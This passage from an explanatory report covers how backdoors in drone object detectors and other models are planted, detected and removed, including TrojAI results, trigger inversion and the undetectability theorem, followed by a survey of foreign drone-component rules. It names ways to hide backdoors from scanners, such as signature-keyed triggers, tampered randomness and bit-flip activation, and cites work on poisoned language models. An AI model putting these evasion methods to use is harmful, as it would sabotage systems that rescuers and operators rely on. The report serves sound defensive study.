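Even a perfect proof would establish only which images trained the model, and not whether any of them were clean-label poisons.

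## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

Since accurate records cannot rule out a backdoor, the buyer also has to examine the trained model.

The usual security tests do not check a trained model for hidden behaviour. A penetration tester tries to break into a system, for example by guessing passwords, forging commands or loading altered firmware. A model backdoor does not give anyone access to the system, so a drone can resist every attempt and still carry one. A code reviewer sees the same program whether or not someone has tampered with the weights. The program differs only if the backdoor is a function hidden in the network's structure, like the small second network beside the wheeled robot's controller.

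### How the TrojAI programme tested scanners

Most of the large-scale evidence on finding model backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020 and ran with NIST. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that closely matches the position of a buyer who has to decide, without seeing the training data, whether to trust a model that somebody else trained.

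The test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. They gave research groups some labelled models to develop scanners on and kept the others secret. NIST then ran each group's scanner on an isolated machine, so that nobody could study the secret models by hand.

The main score was the AUC, which is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.

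Two of the rounds covered object detectors. The first, in 2022, used everyday photographs from COCO. The second used artificial traffic scenes and aerial images from version 2 of the DOTA dataset, according to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*. The triggers made a detector change an object's class, delete or move its bounding box, or add a false one.

The best scanners scored 0.96 in the first round and 0.93 in the second. The second score combines aerial images and traffic scenes, so it doesn't measure performance on aerial detectors alone. NIST also left one of the three detector designs, DETR, out of the aerial part because its training was unstable. DOTA's images, many of them from satellites, differ from those a drone takes at 50 metres.

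### Reconstructing a possible trigger

The most successful method in TrojAI, trigger inversion, works backwards from a wrong answer. The tester chooses an answer y* that an attacker might want and searches for a small change t that produces it on many clean images. In simplified form, the scanner looks for the t that minimises

Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ + t; w), y* ) + λ · size(t)

The sum is low when the change makes the model answer y*. The last term penalises large changes, and λ sets how heavily. The scanner keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts an arbitrary starting pattern in small steps, much as training adjusts weights. It then repeats the search with other target answers. Making a model label every car as a truck normally takes a large change to the picture. If a small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor.

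The search takes much longer for a detector, because the scanner has to test which class the trigger changes into which other class, and where the trigger sits. VisDrone's ten classes give 90 possible class pairs, and COCO's 80 classes give 6,320. Scanners designed for classifiers took about 50 hours per detector on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a group led by Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, first picks the few most promising pairs and then concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly. It finished in a few hundred seconds and, on 594 models from the two rounds, was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for adapted classifier scanners.

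Clean models can also react to small patches. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, a model may learn to label grass as "cow". These accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans", make it hard to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. Some patches fool clean detectors more than half of the time. ODSCAN often recovers only a rough copy of a real trigger, and that copy works 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so natural and planted triggers can look alike. An attacker could also exploit a natural Trojan, so a buyer may want to fix it even though nobody planted it.

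A recovered pattern may also be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers that programs had recovered from a backdoored image classifier, choosing from eight options each time. For one program's results, 92 per cent recognised the easiest trigger and 3 per cent the hardest. A buyer who finds a backdoor this way may therefore not know which object to keep away from the drone.

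Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Abbasi and colleagues report that many trigger inversion tools work against a reusable patch but perform poorly when the trigger changes with each image.

### Analysing weights and internal activations

A tester can also look for a backdoor without running the model. Weight analysis starts with a set of similar models, each known to be clean or backdoored. The tester calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average and largest weights, and uses them to train a program to tell the two groups apart. That program then classifies the suspect model.

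This method is fast, and in TrojAI it worked best on small models. In large ones, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. A drone's object detector is usually small, but the buyer would still need suitable models for comparison.

If a supplier fine-tuned a public model, the tester can subtract the public weights from the supplier's and examine only the differences. This makes a backdoor easier to find if the supplier added it during fine-tuning. But if the backdoor was already in the public weights, most of it may cancel out.

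Other methods examine activations, the values that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. One TrojAI group found that backdoored image classifiers had unusual shortcuts between early and late layers. Another group studied learned controllers that had to cross a simulated grid without stepping into lava. The backdoored controllers stepped into the lava when a trigger appeared.

The second group measured how strongly each part of the controller's view affected its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In one example, a clean controller had a strong aversion to nearby lava even without the trigger, and a backdoored one did not. The scanner scored 0.99, and 0.98 on a new set of randomised grids without adjustment. This is encouraging for learned flight controllers, although a drone's surroundings are far more varied than a grid.

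Reese and colleagues also report an experiment on 40 language models, in which a simple classifier used the models' activations to recognise when a backdoor was active. Its best score averaged 0.935 across the backdoors. But the researchers trained it on examples that contained the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't normally have.

### Scanners on unfamiliar models

A scanner can do well in one test by learning the peculiarities of the models in that test. TrojAI's evaluators ran scanners from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many did much worse than in their own round, although one group's later scanners generalised better.

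ODSCAN also did much worse in tests outside TrojAI. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces DistScan, which examines a detector's raw predictions before the software removes duplicate boxes. On backdoors that affect a whole scene, ODSCAN was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while DistScan averaged about 96 per cent in each of its two main settings. Across 360 more models in 18 settings, some with the BadDet attacks, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87 and ODSCAN's was 0.58.

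DistScan's developers ran this comparison, so it may favour their method. The main tests and the BadDet tests also used everyday photographs, so they are weak evidence about aerial detectors. Still, ODSCAN scored 0.93 in TrojAI and 0.58 here, a large enough gap that a buyer should ask which kinds of backdoor a scanner has been tested on.

Researchers in TrojAI showed that an attacker who knows how a trigger-inversion scanner works can make a backdoor harder for it to find. Abbasi and colleagues describe laboratory attacks in which a model appears harmless until a single bit changes in the computer's memory. A scan of the delivered file could miss such a backdoor.

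Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use either a certification body or a dedicated AI red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched a programme called SABER to build such a team for military AI, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team is meant to attack complete systems under realistic conditions, and the threats it covers include data poisoning. Such exercises could provide the evidence from flight that laboratory studies lack. A red team can plant its own backdoor to measure how much damage one could do, but this does not show whether a supplier has already planted another.

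### Checking images during flight

Software on the drone can check each image for signs of a trigger, instead of scanning the model in advance. Dunnett and colleagues describe a method that changes the background behind an object and runs the detector again. If the object has a trigger, the detector's confidence stays unusually steady as the background changes.

Backdoor checks designed for classifiers seldom work well on object detectors. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) identifies only one earlier method for object detectors that works without access to the model's internals, and that method assumes the defender already knows all about the attack.

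Most of these checks discard a suspicious image, which on a search drone could be the only frame that shows a missing person. *ODPure* (2026) introduces a method that tries to clean the image so that the detector can still use it. One TrojAI group did something similar for image classifiers by blurring pictures, because many triggers are sharp patterns. But a person seen from a drone may be only a few pixels tall, so blurring could erase the person along with the trigger.

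Repeated checks also take time. The rescue drone's detector needs about 48 milliseconds per image. If a check also ran the detector on ten altered copies of each image, it would take more than half a second per image, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 5 metres before the check finished. If the check wrongly flagged one clean image in a hundred, it would raise a false alarm about once a minute.

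### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on clean images, or by pruning it, which means deleting units in the network that seem unnecessary for processing ordinary images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. A more drastic method from one TrojAI group retrains the model on random labels until it can no longer do its normal task and the backdoor no longer works, then trains it on the normal task again with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

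TrojAI scored removal by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

Here A is the attack success rate and C is the clean accuracy. A method scores close to zero if it removes the backdoor but ruins the model, or if it leaves both unchanged.

In a round on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, the triggers still worked 24 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71 per cent for the backdoored models and only 51 per cent for models that had never had a backdoor. A method that corrects the network's activations scored 0.94. It cut the triggers' success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent or more. But its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few buyers have a collection like that.

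TrojAI had no round on removing backdoors from object detectors. Dunnett and colleagues know of only one removal method designed for these detectors. It works on two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN, but not on YOLO, the type the rescue drone uses. Ordinary fine-tuning is easier, but in the BadDet experiments it left most of the disappearance attack in place. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

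### What the buyer of a sealed module can test

A sealed camera module rules out most of these methods, because the buyer sees only its output.

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible with a sealed module? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The weights and some clean images | No |
| Weight analysis | The weights, and usually similar models for comparison | No |
| Activation analysis | The values inside the network as it runs | No |
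| Checking images in operation | A way to run the model on altered images and see its answers | Only if the module accepts images from outside, or roughly, with a screen in front of its camera |
| Retraining or pruning | The weights and permission to replace them | No |

DistScan would not work on such a module either, because the module normally reports its boxes after removing the duplicates.

The buyer could ask the supplier to give the weights to an independent laboratory. Ideally, the laboratory would scan the version that goes on the drone, but converting the model for the drone's chip can make this difficult. Trigger inversion relies on small, smooth changes in the model's output, and rounding the weights and activations during conversion can turn those changes into jumps. If the laboratory scans the original model instead, it can miss anything introduced during conversion.

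### What the undetectability theorem proves

Even a tester with full access may face a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let D be any test that a computer can finish in a reasonable time, with the output 1 meaning "backdoored". A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

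| P( D(backdoored model) = 1 ) − P( D(clean model) = 1 ) |

is too small to be of any practical use. For a scanner that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, the difference is 0.85.

Their first result applies when a tester can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. An attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that opens only when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the private key, the tester cannot in practice produce such an input, however many images they try. A tester who has the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

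The second result covers testers who have full access, including to the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to certain models that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

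The theorem does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, and TrojAI's scanners found many. The backdoor in the theorem's first result would probably be hard to trigger through a camera, because the image would have to carry an exact digital code despite noise, distance and compression. The second result applies to particular learning methods and does not establish that backdoors would be undetectable in a typical drone detector, which learns its own features. The theorem also does not rule out removing a backdoor without first detecting it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that this may be practical.

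An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger enters the model only through false labels, so the training software has to learn it from a limited number of labelled examples. A defender with the weights and as many examples, including some with the trigger, could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

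The proof does not cover attackers who tamper with weights or random numbers, or who carefully alter images to suit a secret rule. It also applies only to reconstructing the rule, not to discovering that a backdoor exists. A buyer testing a new drone has no triggered examples, but investigators might collect some after a series of suspicious failures.

### Why most alarms would be false

How far a buyer can trust an alarm depends on how common backdoors are. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, half of the 128 training models in TrojAI's aerial round had one. Nobody knows the share among drone models in service, but it is presumably much lower.

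Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. Out of 100,000 models, the scanner would produce these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8 per cent, are real. If half of the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be real. If a model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

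An armed force with 200 different models in its fleet could expect about ten false alarms and would most likely have no backdoored models. Grounding every drone whose model triggered an alarm would therefore do a lot of harm for little benefit, so it makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason for further tests.

A second scanner with the same error rates would repeat 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones, so about 24 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. A third would raise this to about 85 per cent. But each extra test also clears some backdoored models by mistake, and after three tests 27 of the original 100 would have been cleared.

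This calculation assumes that the scanners make mistakes independently. Two trigger-inversion scanners may both react to the same natural Trojan, and if the second repeats every false alarm of the first, the share of alarms that are real stays at about 1.8 per cent. A different kind of test is more likely to help, such as comparing the weights with a trusted copy or looking for the recovered trigger in the training images. If many drones carry identical copies of one model, scanning more than one copy adds almost no information. The fleet needs one thorough examination of that model and a hash check on every aircraft.

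## Rules on foreign drone components and what they check

A government that cannot reliably test a drone's AI model can still decide whose drones to allow. Most rules now in force use either a country test, based on where the product was made, or a company test, based on who made it. Some apply the test to individual parts as well as the whole aircraft. Few cover how the product behaves, and hardly any mention training data.

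### What US agencies may buy

Section 848 of the US defence act for 2020 bars the defence department from buying or operating drones made in China or by companies based there. The ban also covers drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras or gimbals, and drones that use Chinese ground control systems, "operating software", network connections or data storage. Section 817 of the 2023 act added Russia, Iran and North Korea, and extended the ban to drones that contractors use in their work for the department.

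"Operating software" might include a detector that a Chinese company trained. It would be hard to apply the phrase to one that an American company trained on VisDrone, because the company developed the software in the United States and only the images came from China. The section does not mention datasets or labelling. It does not list batteries either, so a compliant drone can still depend on Chinese ones.

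The American Security Drone Act, part of the 2024 defence act, covers federal agencies in general and mainly tests which company a drone comes from. That company must not be on a list from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, according to *FCC Exempts Certain Drones From Covered List*, an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq. Since December 2025, with some exceptions, agencies may not operate drones from listed companies or pay for them with federal grants. The test applies to the company that makes or assembles the drone, not to whoever labelled the training images or trained the AI model.

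The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, checks products against these laws and publishes a list of those that pass, called the Blue UAS list. The list has one part for whole drones and another for components and software. According to a department determination attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), assessors check compliance with section 848, section 817 and the American Security Drone Act, then test cybersecurity, including "rigorous penetration testing".

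The department considers the listed products "validated as cyber secure". Its description of the assessment covers hardware, software, supply chains and data privacy but mentions no test of a trained model, and a penetration test would not normally reveal a model backdoor. The assessors may do more than the department has published. Based on what is public, a listing gives some assurance about where a drone's parts come from and how well it resists intruders, but very little about whether its detector has a hidden trigger.

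### The Covered List and "any associated software"

Those procurement laws do not bind private buyers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can affect what they buy because most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on its Covered List cannot get a new authorisation. The FCC has to add whatever the national security authorities determine to be an unacceptable risk, and does not choose the entries itself.

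Until December 2025, the FCC's list covered equipment and services from 12 named entities, all linked to China or Russia, according to the law firm Wiley in *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). On 22 December the FCC added all drones and "critical components" produced in any foreign country, the first entry to cover a whole category of product.

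The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) includes the government's definition of critical components. It names eight groups, "and any associated software":

- data transmission devices
- communications systems
- flight controllers
- ground control stations and controllers
- navigation systems
- sensors and cameras
- batteries and battery management systems
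- motors

The producer's nationality does not matter for this entry, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). A Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could therefore pass the country test, while an American company's factory in Taiwan would fail it.

DJI and Autel also face a company test under section 1709 of the 2025 defence act. Wiley explains that their communications and video equipment would be covered even if they made it in the United States. The same kinds of equipment would also be covered if they came from a company that has a joint venture, technology-sharing or licensing agreement with them. An American manufacturer that licensed a vision model from DJI might therefore have its own camera added to the list. The law could cover the model's weights in this case, but only because of the agreement with DJI.

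The scope of "any associated software" is less certain. A detector built into a foreign-made drone camera seems to be covered, since the camera is a critical component and the detector is its software. A detector on the companion computer is a harder case because companion computers are not among the eight groups, although the definition is not limited to those groups. The FCC also interprets "critical components" as parts designed and intended primarily for drones, so a general-purpose camera that someone could attach to a drone does not count. By the same reasoning, a detector trained on everyday photographs would probably not count.

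Datasets and labels are even harder for these rules to cover, because the finished drone does not contain them. The FCC also authorises devices, not files, so a developer who downloads foreign weights does not have to submit them for approval.

Applicants themselves certify that their equipment was not produced abroad. The FCC can act against false certifications but requires no specific documents as evidence. A manufacturer can at least name the factory that made a motor, but an honest applicant might not know what to certify for a model whose images, labels, starting weights and fine-tuning came from four countries.

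### The exemptions and the 65 per cent rule

On 7 January 2026, 16 days into the ban, the FCC exempted products on the Blue UAS list and those that qualify as "domestic end products" under the Buy American rules. AVweb's *FCC Rolls Back Foreign Drone Ban* cites a Reuters report that a Pentagon review had raised concerns about the ban's effect on farmers, public safety agencies and commercial operators.

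To qualify as a domestic end product, a drone must be manufactured in the United States and meet this condition:

cost of domestic components / total cost > 0.65

Suppose a $2,000 drone contains a $600 foreign camera with a detector inside, and the rest of its components are American. The domestic share is 70 per cent, so the drone qualifies. The camera might still need its own authorisation if its maker wanted to sell it separately. Suppose the integrator then replaces it with an American camera at the same price and downloads free detector weights from abroad. The domestic share rises to 100 per cent, because the weights cost nothing.

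Both exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027. On 21 July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended them to 1 January 2028, after the defence department issued a new determination.

A company whose drone doesn't qualify for either exemption can apply for a conditional approval, which the defence department or the Department of Homeland Security grants or refuses. Fifteen companies had one by 21 July, including Switzerland's Verity, for drones that check warehouse stock, and Hungary's ABZ Innovation. These approvals were originally due to expire at the end of 2026. They now last as long as the company keeps to its plan for moving production to the United States and the product passes updated vetting.

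According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, applicants must supply a detailed bill of materials and the country of origin of all components, software and firmware. They must also disclose their owners, their directors' nationalities and any supplier they could not replace. This is the FCC procedure that gives officials the best opportunity to ask about a model. But Steptoe's list of requirements does not mention datasets, weights or labelling contractors, and an applicant could accurately describe a detector as American software without saying what it was trained on. Moving production to a new factory does not by itself change the model, because the company can install the same weights file there.

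DRONELIFE (2026) reports that the FCC gave no detailed reasons for individual approvals, so outsiders cannot tell how closely officials examine the software. The first four approvals included three drones and security software from the company Mobilicom.

One exemption does depend on what the drone can do. Foreign-made toys are exempt from the list if they weigh less than 150 grams, fly for less than ten minutes and have no camera, satellite navigation or network connection, among other conditions. Without a camera, such a toy has no images for a vision model to misinterpret.

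Under a rule that took effect on 13 October 2026, the FCC refuses to authorise some devices that contain "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the Covered List, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. The rule applies wherever the device was made, if the component's maker would itself be barred from getting that kind of device authorised. The FCC has already used it to stop the sale of two products with chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. The rule covers hardware, so a model that a listed company trained and published as a file would not trigger it.

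### Drones already on the market

The December listing applies to new models. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and companies can generally continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier. Users therefore don't suddenly lose equipment, but any risk from those drones remains.

The FCC's rules would normally also bar makers of listed equipment from making many changes to models it had already authorised. In January 2026 its engineering office waived this restriction for software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". The first waiver covered Class I changes, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These do not worsen a device's reported radio performance. In May the FCC extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029 and widened it to similar Class II software updates, which can affect radio performance.

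The government justified the ban partly by arguing that a foreign manufacturer could disable drones through updates, but the waiver still allows updates. Blocking them would be worse for many owners, because attackers could exploit flaws that the manufacturer was no longer allowed to fix. However, the waiver leaves the security of these drones dependent on the same companies the listing was meant to exclude. An update could also contain a retrained detector, and the FCC's authorisation process would not test its weights.

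The FCC may tighten the rules on older models. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) describes a proposal of 17 July to stop the import and marketing of previously authorised drones, drone components and video surveillance equipment from nine companies, including the agricultural drone maker XAG. The proposal would not make it illegal to fly a drone someone already owns. Four days later, the FCC (2026) asked for comments on banning commercial sales of foreign-made "military-grade" drones. In late October, Wiley described the FCC's more permanent rules for older equipment as still pending.

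### DJI in court

DJI's best-known court case concerns a different list, the defence department's register of Chinese military companies. The department first listed DJI in October 2022, and the company sued two years later, according to a Global Times article based largely on DJI's account, *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026). A lower court ruled for the department in 2025.

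On 14 August 2026, a federal appeals court partly reversed that decision. PetaPixel's *DJI Lands Partial Win in Legal Fight Over 'Chinese Military Company' Designation* (2026) reports that the judges upheld the finding that DJI knowingly accepts Chinese government assistance. The finding is based on China's recognition of DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center. DJI argued that the department was enforcing its rules selectively, since companies such as Volkswagen and Nissan have the same status, but the judges rejected this argument.

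They sided with DJI on whether it contributes to China's defence industrial base. The department had blacked out its entire explanation in the public version of the record, so the lower court had no public reasons for upholding the finding. That court must now consider whether the classified explanation supports the finding. DJI called the ruling "a significant step toward correcting an unjustified designation".

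The case is about DJI's relationship with the Chinese state, so its outcome will not show whether any DJI drone has a hidden function. A DJI win would not take the company off the Covered List, because that entry has a separate legal basis. DJI is also appealing against US restrictions on its products, and relies on the OnDefend audit in that appeal.

### The Commerce rule and the 2026 defence act

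The Commerce Department had listed AI software, which the FCC's eight component groups leave out, among the components it might regulate. Commerce sent a rule to the White House for review in October 2025, then withdrew it in January 2026. The withdrawal did not affect the FCC's Covered List, which is independent of Commerce's work. The rule probably would not have covered poisoned datasets, because Commerce's earlier notice had no question about where training data came from.

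Section 1513 of the defence act for 2026 requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, and to build the framework into its contracts. None of the drone rules described above mentions data poisoning. However, the section would affect a drone manufacturer only through the resulting contract terms, which might require a supplier to test its training data, or only to certify that it has a policy.

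Section 1532 of the same act orders the department to remove AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, from its systems. This rule applies to a model based on which company made it, so it would keep a DeepSeek model off a military drone's companion computer but would not exclude an American detector trained on photographs from Tianjin.

### India, the United Kingdom and the European Union

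India has banned imports of complete drones and drone kits since February 2022, with exceptions for defence, security and research. The ban applies to imports from every country but does not cover components, so an Indian company can assemble a civilian drone from Chinese parts. Makers of military drones may not use Chinese components. The army also plans to inspect firmware, which would be a rare case among these rules of checking the product itself.

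Britain has no equivalent of section 848. The defence ministry says it operates no Chinese-manufactured drones, but this is its practice rather than a legal ban. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies can exclude a supplier that threatens national security, and ministers can put such a supplier on a debarment list. Officials assess each company case by case. Checking only the company that made the K3 boats would not have found the Chinese parts in their cameras.

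The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, whatever their origin. It excludes products certified under the EU's main aviation safety regulation and products developed exclusively for defence or national security. Most small civilian drones carry a CE mark and don't need that certification, so the act appears to cover them. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

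Manufacturers will have to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, handle vulnerabilities, provide security updates and keep a software bill of materials. They must also exercise due diligence over components they get from others. A regulator could reasonably treat pretrained weights as such a component, but the act does not name weights, datasets or labelling.

The EU's AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, against the manipulation of training data and pretrained components in high-risk systems. But the act, as adopted in 2024, handles drones mainly through aviation law. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to AI used as a safety component of a drone. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The act also exempts purely military systems. Manufacturers of other drones will have to follow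 the requirements on manipulation only if these are added to aviation rules or if their product falls into another high-risk category.

| Rule | Test | Does it reach datasets, weights or labelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 848 | Country and company, for the drone, certain parts and operating software | Perhaps weights developed in a listed country |
| American Security Drone Act | Company | No |
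| Blue UAS assessment | Country and company, plus penetration testing | No published check of any of them |
| Covered List, foreign-made drones | Country, for the drone and critical components with their software | Probably weights inside a covered component |
| Covered List, DJI and Autel | Company, including partners and licensees | Weights only, through an agreement with either company |
| Domestic end product exemption | Country, by share of cost | No |
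| Conditional approval | Origin of components, software and firmware, plus a plan to move production | Perhaps weights, if officials treat them as software |
| FCC rule on logic-bearing components | Company, for hardware | No |
| 2026 defence act, section 1513 | Security framework for AI | Data poisoning, once contracts include it |
| 2026 defence act, section 1532 | Company, for AI models | DeepSeek's models, but not datasets or labelling |
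| India | Country, plus planned firmware inspection for the army | No |
| United Kingdom | Company, case by case | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of the product and its upkeep | Perhaps weights, as a component |
| EU AI Act | Safeguards in high-risk AI | Datasets and pretrained components, but mostly not directly for drones |

### The dispute over origin bans

Supporters of origin rules do not need to show that anyone has tampered with a drone. The December determination argues that some foreign legal systems can compel a company to hand over live data or change a drone's behaviour through an update. It adds that the United States has no assurance that those governments will not withhold updates, tamper with particular devices or "subtly degrade" their performance. A poisoned detector would fit that last description. An audit of today's software cannot rule out a government order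 next year, but excluding the supplier removes the company that would receive it.

The argument for origin rules is stronger for model backdoors than for hidden transmissions, because inspectors are much worse at finding backdoors. A clean inspection does little to lower the risk of a backdoor, so the buyer has to choose suppliers who are less likely to plant one. An origin rule is a crude way to do this, but it doesn't depend on a working scanner.

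How much a rule on foreign components reduces the risk of a backdoor depends on which suppliers it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent, half of it from the drone's manufacturer and half from the supplier of the weights. If the rule replaces the manufacturer with a completely trustworthy one that uses the same weights, the risk falls to about 2.5 per cent.

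Origin rules also address dependence on a rival. China demonstrated this dependence when its sanctions forced Skydio to ration batteries. According to Drones Magazin's *America can strengthen national security and allied supply chains*, the American trade body AUVSI calls the listing of DJI and Autel a necessary step, citing security vulnerabilities and market distortions. AUVSI represents an industry that includes competitors of DJI and Autel.

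AUVSI also points out that the FCC went beyond the expected focus on China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the ban as treating all foreign countries alike as written, but widely understood to target China. This breadth weakens the security argument because the determination relies on the laws of "certain" foreign countries, while the rule treats a drone from Switzerland like one from China until someone grants an exemption.

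The determination also aims to build up American drone manufacturing, which makes it harder to infer risk from the rules. In January the defence department found that Blue UAS products posed no unacceptable risk, but still gave their exemption an end date because reliance on any foreign country leaves the domestic industry vulnerable. A product could therefore lose its exemption even if no one has found a fault in it.

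Critics also object to the ban's effect on users. Farmers and rescue services may have fewer or more expensive options, and a rescue team that cannot afford a replacement drone loses a working search tool to avoid a risk that nobody has measured. The exemptions and the continued sale of older models reduce these effects, but they also delay any security benefit from the ban.

The country test can favor drones that are more exposed to data poisoning. An American drone with American parts can qualify as a domestic end product even if its integrator fine-tuned weights that a stranger had trained on an unverified copy of VisDrone and uploaded. A Taiwanese company's drone would need a conditional approval or a place on the Blue UAS list before anyone could sell it in the United States, even if the company trained its detector from scratch on its own photographs, labeled them in-house and kept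 signed records of every step. A buyer could learn far more about where the Taiwanese drone's model came from than the American one's.
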